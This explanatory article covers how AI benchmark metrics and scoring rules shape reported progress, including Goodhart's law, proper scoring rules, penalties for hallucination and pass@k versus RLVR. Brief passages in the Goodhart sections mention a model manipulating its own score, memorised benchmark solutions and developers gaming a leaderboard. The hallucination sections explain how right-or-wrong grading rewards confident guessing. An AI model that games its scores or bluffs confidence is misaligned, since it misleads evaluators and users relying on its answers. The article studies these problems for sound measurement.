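# Choosing a metric for AI progress: how the scoring function shapes what is measured, optimised and reported

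## What a metric is and why it can mislead

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a metric is a rule for turning what a model does into a number. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and officials cite them as evidence of what AI systems can and cannot do. Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks, each with a set way of marking the answer. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This training enables them to answer questions, write programs and work through longer tasks.

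A metric always stands in for the quality that someone wants to measure. A hospital thinking of buying a model, for example, wants to know whether the model gives sound advice, but the figure it can look up is the share of medical exam questions the model answered correctly. Sound advice is the target quality, and the exam score is a proxy for it. Whether the hospital should trust the proxy depends on the choices somebody made in turning the model's raw output into the published score.

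### From one question to a published figure

A test might ask a model "What is 17 × 24?", with 408 in the answer key. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. It generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "4", then 0.8 to "0", then 0.7 to "8".

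An evaluator can calculate two different scores from this. One is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, which here is (0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.23. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. The other is exact match, which depends only on the finished answer. It is 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 if it does not, so 418 scores the same as a blank. With the probabilities above, the model writes 408 about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50).

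Exact match is a scoring function, a rule for scoring a single answer. An evaluator might ask a model 500 questions, find that 310 answers are correct and report an accuracy of 62%. The scoring function and the averaging together make up the metric. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other choices that go into such a figure: the version of the model, the template that wraps each question, the settings for picking tokens, the tools the model may use and the number of tokens it may generate. Changing any of these may change the 62%, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

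If the developer tests models of several sizes on the same 500 questions, the 62% becomes one point on a scaling curve, a plot of the metric against model size, training data or computation. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. This is hard to avoid because the values span such a wide range. According to figures in a thesis by Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the computation used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before the now standard Transformer design appeared in 2017, and about every 1.2 years afterwards.

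When developers increase parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, the cross-entropy loss falls along a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where C is the computation and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor. With b = 0.05 that factor is about 0.89, so three tenfold increases reduce a loss of 3.00 to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b·log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On a linear horizontal axis, the last tenfold increase would fill nine tenths of the width, and the same figures would look like a steep drop followed by a plateau.

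As Kearns points out, the original scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text from the same distribution as its training data. They do not describe how well it does arithmetic or gives medical advice. A model whose loss falls steadily will generally get better at tasks too, but the power law for the loss does not determine how the 62% will change. Task performance can rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and this pattern is behind many reports of "emergent abilities" in larger models.

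### A reliable metric can measure the wrong thing

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they study traits such as extraversion that nobody can observe directly. A good questionnaire needs what they call construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is supposed to capture. A metric is reliable if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same number, but it can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong quality.

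SWE-bench Verified, for some time a standard test of programming ability, shows how a metric can be consistent and still mislead. It requires a model to repair real faults in open-source software and marks each repair by running automated tests. Repeating the tests on the same repair almost always gives the same result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and had found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. On the flawed problems, the metric consistently measured whether a repair matched the test writer's expectations.

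The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors looked at problems that a good model kept failing, where faulty tests would be expected. The audit also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which would raise scores, while faulty tests would lower them. A reader who saw a score near 80% could not tell how much each kind of error had affected it. Carro and colleagues trace this kind of trouble to treating the criterion (does the repair work?) and the metric (does it pass the tests?) as the same thing, which leaves an evaluator with nothing to check the metric against.

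### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests from the start. But the most familiar warning about proxies comes from monetary policy and is about measures that were sound until people began to use them.

In 1970 economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, estimated how much money people and firms hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank took this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relationship held. The limits were abolished in 1971. Over the next two years, bank lending and "broad" money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) puts much of the blame on the reform. Banks were now free to compete, and they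 offered such high rates on deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. The relationship continued to hold for the narrower measure of money, on which the Bank relied less. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

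Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The evidence was thin, since it came from a handful of countries in three turbulent years, and the Bank of England's critics had a simpler explanation for the British case, that monetary policy had been too lax. Goodhart's 1997 restatement is nonetheless firmer. It drops "tend to", so that a regularity a government relies on "will collapse".

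Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law independently and, Manheim and Garrabrant think, arguably earlier. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to the test questions, so the scores lost their value as evidence and the pupils missed lessons they might have had instead.

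The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the spread of audit in British universities. She credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as more of them are expected to get one.

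These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about an authority that tries to use a correlation for control. It requires no cheating; the banks in his story were doing what the reform had invited them to do. Campbell's involves people with a stake in the number and includes damage to the activity itself. Strathern's leaves out the statistical regularity and the hedge, which makes it easy to remember but rather hard to test, because a measure can become somewhat worse without ceasing to be good. In AI, Goodhart's claim applies when a benchmark score stops predicting usefulness after developers have trained towards it. If the developers have also neglected everything that no benchmark covers, the second half of Campbell's claim applies too.

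### Four ways in which optimisation breaks a proxy

None of the three explains why a proxy fails. Manheim and Garrabrant try to, and they define a Goodhart effect strictly, as one that occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, every possible state of the world has a true value G, which is hidden from the decision-maker, and a measured value M, which is visible. The decision-maker accepts only states in which M is above some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail, which often occur together.

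Regressional Goodhart arises from noise alone. If M equals G plus random error, then selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and a lucky error. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has selected partly for lucky guesses. The effect is easy to calculate when G and the error are normally distributed. On a 500-question test with scores around 62%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If the versions' true accuracies also vary by about two points, a version that scores four points above the average can be expected to be only two points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is also the mildest form of Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that it is the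 easiest form to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds, and no such discount is available. Among ordinary summaries, the number of words shared with a human-written reference may be a fair guide to quality, but a program that maximised this overlap could produce a jumble of likely words that nobody would call a summary. This can happen because the evaluator fitted too simple a rule to the ordinary cases, or because the world behaves differently at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to record. Either way, data from the ordinary range give little warning. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

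Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal only if someone intervenes on length, for example by training a model to write longer answers. They would treat picking the longest of several existing answers as selection, and count the disappointment as a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart. An evaluator who sees only the scores may be unable to tell selection from intervention, and the 2022 paper predicted that causal and regressional effects would look alike in its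 experiments.

The adversarial form involves a second party whose aims differ from those of the people running the metric. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers. According to an investigation by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Landgrebe and Smith, some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. The site's operators wanted to rank models by quality, but the companies wanted a high rank. Statistically, this is the same as the lucky-guess problem, except that a party outside the operators' control causes it on purpose. The second party may also be the model, if it is capable enough to manipulate its own score.

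*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects to grouping the four forms together. It argues that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The objection is a strong one, because Goodhart saw a relationship break down, whereas under plain noise the relationship still holds and the top-scoring model is just a little worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional form is still worth including for readers of leaderboards, because it occurs every time someone picks the top-scoring model.

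### Problems that share the name

Strictly defined, Goodhart's law covers only some misleading numbers, though people who write about AI benchmarks often invoke it for any of them. It helps to distinguish three situations.

A metric can mislead even when nobody is optimising for it. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the scoring function may give no credit for nearly right answers, which hides steady progress until the score suddenly rises. Kearns cites studies in which changing just the names in an arithmetic problem shifted a model's score. These are failures of construct validity, and they would occur even if the benchmark had been kept secret until the day of the test.

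Optimising for a metric changes the model. Developers may train on material that resembles the benchmark, or keep whichever design scores best. This weakens the link between the score and the quality it is meant to measure, which is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The training objective is also a proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that in most real applications it only approximates what the developer intends.

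A researcher can also compute several metrics and report only the one with the most striking result. This changes neither the model nor the metrics, so each metric is as good a proxy as before, but the reader sees a biased selection of them.

Evaluators can separate optimisation from the other two problems by saving the model's answers and scoring them again by other rules. If the problem was a crude scoring function or a convenient choice of metric, the saved answers still contain the information needed to correct it. If developers have optimised the model against the metric, the answers themselves have changed, and the evaluator needs new questions or an independent measure of the target quality.

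All three are still worth discussing together, because from outside they look the same, with the number moving further than the quality did, and because each makes the others worse. A flaw in a scoring function is harmless to a model that nobody trains on it, but once somebody does, the model can learn to exploit the flaw. A metric that a researcher chose because it gave a striking curve may be what others optimise for the next year. Optimising against a metric can also be hard to distinguish from choosing one after the fact. A company does the first if it tests twenty models on one leaderboard and publishes the best score, and the second if it tests one model on twenty leaderboards and publishes the best score.

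## Choosing what earns credit on a single answer

Before an evaluator can average scores, someone has to decide how much credit each answer earns. The strictest rules give credit only for a perfect answer. Others give partial credit for a near miss, or use the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. The choice of rule can change which of two models scores higher, even on a single question.

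### Six scores for the same question

Six scoring functions are common in research on language models. Exact match and token edit distance compare the model's text with a reference answer. The other four apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives each option j a probability pⱼ, and q is the probability it gives to the correct option.

- Exact match: 1 or 0, as defined earlier.
- Token edit distance: the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the text into the reference.
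- Multiple-choice grade: 1 if q is the largest of the probabilities, 0 otherwise.
- Probability of the correct choice: q.
- Log score: −ln q, which for a one-token answer is the cross-entropy loss on that token.
- Brier score: Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)², where yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

Suppose the question is again 17 × 24, now with the options 408, 418, 480 and 391, and each of four models writes the option it gives the highest probability. Each digit counts as one token. Lower is better for edit distance, the log score and the Brier score.

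| Model | Probabilities for 408, 418, 480, 391 | Answer | Exact match and multiple-choice grade | Edit distance | Probability of correct choice | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 408 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| X | 0.45, 0.55, 0, 0 | 418 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Y | 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.40 | 391 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.01, 0.99, 0, 0 | 418 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

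Exact match and the multiple-choice grade give the same score to X, which nearly chose correctly, and Z, which was almost certain of a wrong answer. Under edit distance, Z moves above Y, because 418 shares two digits with the correct answer, 408, and 391 shares none. Edit distance measures only how closely the digits match, so it ranks 480, which is two edits from 408 and off by 72, above 391, which is three edits away and off by 17.

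X overtakes W on the probability of the correct choice and on the log score, because it gives the correct choice 0.45 and W gives it 0.40. On the Brier score, W is ahead again. The log score depends only on q, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability, and X put all of it on one wrong answer. The Brier score can therefore mislead, because it can improve when the correct option has become no more probable. A model that gives 0.25 to the correct option and 0.75 to one wrong option has a Brier score of 1.125. If it spreads the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options, its score improves to 0.75. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on two collections of exam questions. Early in training, the models' Brier scores improved while their accuracy stayed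 at chance, and the scores were still no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

Exact match and the multiple-choice grade agree in the table but often differ in practice. A model that writes "17 × 24 = 408" fails exact match if the key contains only "408", but its multiple-choice grade stays at 1 because that grade depends on the probabilities. Exact match and edit distance also respond differently to gradual improvement. If each of the L tokens in an answer is independently right with probability p, the chance of an exact match is p^L. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) approximates the expected edit distance as L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The choice between the two metrics can therefore change the shape of a scaling curve.

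The probability of the correct choice and the log score always rank models the same way on a single question, but their averages can rank them differently. If one model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives both 0.45, the first has the higher average probability, 0.50 against 0.45. But its average log score is far worse, at 2.31 against 0.80, where lower is better.

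Scores that use probabilities carry more information than right-or-wrong marks. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated the calibration of a test, which means estimating how hard each question is from the results of many test-takers. Calibration needed 30 to 60 times fewer test-takers with probabilities than with right-or-wrong marks. The simulated probabilities had almost no noise, however, so the advantage may be smaller with real models.

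### Proper scoring rules

A stated probability of 70% is useful if claims given that probability are true about 70% of the time, a property statisticians call calibration. Some scoring functions encourage calibration and others discourage it. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p, reports x, and receives a penalty S(x, y), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, x = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

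For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is usually written (x − y)², which is half the sum over both options. Its expected value is

E[S] = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p
= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is zero only when x = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper.

The probability assigned to the correct choice is not a proper score. A forecaster who is 70% sure of "yes" can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for reporting 70%, but 0.70 for reporting 100%. Thresholded accuracy, which checks only whether the report was on the right side of one half, is proper but not strictly proper. With the same belief, reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all have a 30% chance of counting as wrong, so exaggerating confidence doesn't change the expected score. The multiple-choice grade has the same weakness,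 so a developer who selects models by it has no reason to prefer one with well-calibrated confidence.

An evaluator who wants a strictly proper rule still has to choose which one. A perfect forecaster comes first under all of them, but *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a real example from a comparison of day-ahead solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its mean log score was infinite, against Dublin's 0.587. A log score is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, and one such forecast makes the mean infinite too.

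The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found it unacceptable that the log score treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". An argument for the log score is that a forecaster's result depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), it is essentially the only strictly proper rule with this property when there are more than two outcomes. It is also easy to interpret, because for independent events it ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for choosing among proper rules, and practice remains divided.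 According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also decline to answer, but exact match scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models "hallucinate", meaning they produce plausible falsehoods with apparent confidence.

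Part of their explanation is that pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises cross-entropy loss, a log score that pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If the model has not learned one of these birthdays, it spreads its probability over many possible dates and will usually write a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove that for such facts a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% wrong.

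Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but developers choose models largely by benchmark scores. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability c of being correct earns c points on average, and an abstention earns none. Any guess that could be right, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

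The remedy they favour is an old one from school examinations. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model that answers with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)L points, which is more than 0 only if c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) An evaluator who wants to avoid negative marks can instead give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), so both schemes produce the same rankings.

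Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | −60 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

A leads by 10 points on accuracy, but B leads by 20 with a penalty of one point per error and by 80 with a penalty of three. The two models tie at a penalty of one third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. A has 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones than B, so its additional guesses succeeded a quarter of the time. Whether A is the better model depends on whether guesses with that success rate are worth having.

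OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

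### Telling the model how errors count

If a test doesn't state its penalty for errors, a model tuned to answer above 50% confidence will answer too often when the test assumes a threshold of 90%. No model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the rule in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because an error loses three points.

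*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which the same team published in *Nature* in 2026, tests the idea. With no information about scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%). GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2% when both models were asked for a best guess. It almost stopped abstaining, but on balance fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right. Its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible, but they had made it look less knowledgeable than the older model when only accuracy was scored.

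The researchers also gave four leading models a simple safeguard: generate two answers, ask the same model whether they are consistent, and abstain if they are not. When the questions didn't state a scoring rule, the safeguard reduced accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised Gemini's score on the same answers from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models also gained. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

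Without the safeguard, the ranking of the four models also changed with the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy. It narrowly took second place when the researchers applied a one-point penalty that the questions had not mentioned, but came last again when the questions did mention it, because stating the rule raised the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4 much more. The experiment shows which models and safeguards a given rule would favour, but it does not test whether training against penalties makes models more honest in ordinary use.

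### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The clearest recent example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It put 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to 36 models, with instructions that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Its index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore one point, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. Partly correct answers count the same as abstentions.

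Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but led the index, with a score of 4.8, because it made fewer errors. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question, and so scored zero, would have come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place from Claude 4.1 Opus by answering more questions correctly, even though, as The Decoder reported, it still gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right.

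That 88% is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including abstentions. The rate is a poor guide on its own. The lowest in Artificial Analysis's standings from earlier in 2026 was 1%, for a model with about one billion parameters. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it does not know the answer to. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Model B in the example above has a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it learned the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it declined, its rate would be 10/20, or 50%, with no more errors than before.

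By December 2026, accuracy and the penalised score no longer put different models at the top of the table. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third lowest.

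Other evaluators have adopted similar rules. According to the *Nature* paper, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with the same one-point penalty. The version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs is stricter, giving no credit for legal work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Composite scores tend to dilute the penalty. In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka.

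Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, supplements accuracy with a different measure, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate. The *Nature* paper criticises this measure because a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always reports 0% has the worst possible error. A Brier score for the model's confidence in its own answers would penalise the second model but still give the first a perfect score, so an evaluator needs accuracy as well.

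### Objections to penalties

Any single penalty is arbitrary. An invented meaning for an acronym does much less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, so a benchmark that mixes many subjects cannot have one correct value of L. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the question states it, and they recommend testing at several thresholds.

An evaluator who can obtain honest probabilities can also avoid choosing a single threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a family of scores, one for each threshold θ between 0 and 1, in which a false alarm is penalised θ/(1 − θ) times as heavily as a miss. If a false alarm is a wrong answer and a miss is abstaining on a question the model would have got right, this is the penalty t/(1 − t) again. An equal mixture of the whole family is the Brier score, and a mixture that gives much more weight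 to thresholds near 0 and 1 is the log score. The evaluator can use either mixture to cover every threshold at once, or plot the score at each threshold in a Murphy diagram.

Developers can also optimise for a penalised score. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero when an error lost three or nine points, so their developers could have raised those scores by making them refuse everything. A model that can tell what it knows would score higher still by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold, which makes this problem less serious. A deeper problem is that a model might learn to follow a stated scoring rule without becoming any more careful when no rule is stated. Users rarely state a threshold, and the *Nature* paper concedes that tests without stated rules are closer to real use.

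Penalties also need a grader that can distinguish an abstention from an answer. "I would guess 1809" is partly both, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Many benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which leaves those errors unpenalised.

### Which rule suits which use

Exact match is the right choice when an answer is worthless unless every part is correct, as with an account number or a dose, provided the evaluator first removes formatting differences. Edit distance suits transcripts and other output that a person will correct, because the number of edits is a fair estimate of the work left to do. The multiple-choice grade is easy to compute and allows comparison with years of published results, but it gives little information about models that score near chance.

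Researchers tracking small models or a training run can learn more from the log score or the probability of the correct choice, which often change when accuracy does not. Both require access to the model's probabilities. For forecasts and diagnoses, where the probability is the answer, the scoring rule should be strictly proper. The log score suits cases such as rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, and the Brier score suits those where one overconfident mistake should not decide a ranking.

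If people will act on a model's answers without checking them, abstentions should score better than errors, and the penalty for an error should be based on the actual losses it causes. A company that loses three times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one should deduct three points for a wrong answer if a right one earns one point. An evaluator who cannot estimate the losses can publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply their own penalties.

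## Combining attempts and tasks into one number

A benchmark result usually combines scores from many tasks, and often from several attempts at each task. How evaluators combine these scores can determine which model ranks highest.

### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

Because the choice of tokens is partly random, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator can report:

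- success on one attempt, or pass@1: p
- success on at least one of k attempts, or pass@k: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success on all k attempts, or all-k success (sometimes written pass^k): p^k

The benchmark score is the average of one of these per-task scores over all the tasks. Suppose model A solves each task on half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

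| | One attempt | pass@5 | All 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, of failing all five attempts at a task, and the same probability of succeeding on all five. Repeated attempts make no difference to B, because its result on each task is always the same.

Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with automated tests can let A try five times and keep whichever program passes. All-k success matters when nobody checks the answers, as when a company lets a model handle refunds. Each customer gets a single attempt, and the company needs the model to handle the hundredth refund as well as the first. B is the better choice for that job, provided the company can find out which half of the tasks B solves.

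An evaluator who makes exactly k attempts per task gets a noisy estimate of pass@k. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The result is the share of possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.83 with p = 3/10. Its estimates are too low on average.

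When the number of attempts, k, is large, the score depends mostly on the hardest tasks. With 256 attempts, a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success, and a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 23% chance. On a single attempt, their chances differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over a case in which pass@1 and pass@k lead to opposite conclusions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Developers use RLVR widely for mathematics and programming, and it usually raises pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*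 whether it also lets a model solve problems it previously could not.

They compared "base" models, which had not yet undergone RLVR, with the trained versions. The models included Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered six sets of mathematics problems, as well as programming and problems with images. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

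Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts by about five percentage points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained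 model can solve.

Not all of their figures fit this conclusion. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 on the easier MATH500 test (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six were level with the base model or slightly ahead.

Lucky guesses can also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the base model had solved, and for four of the six the trained model had solved. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass every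 test.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

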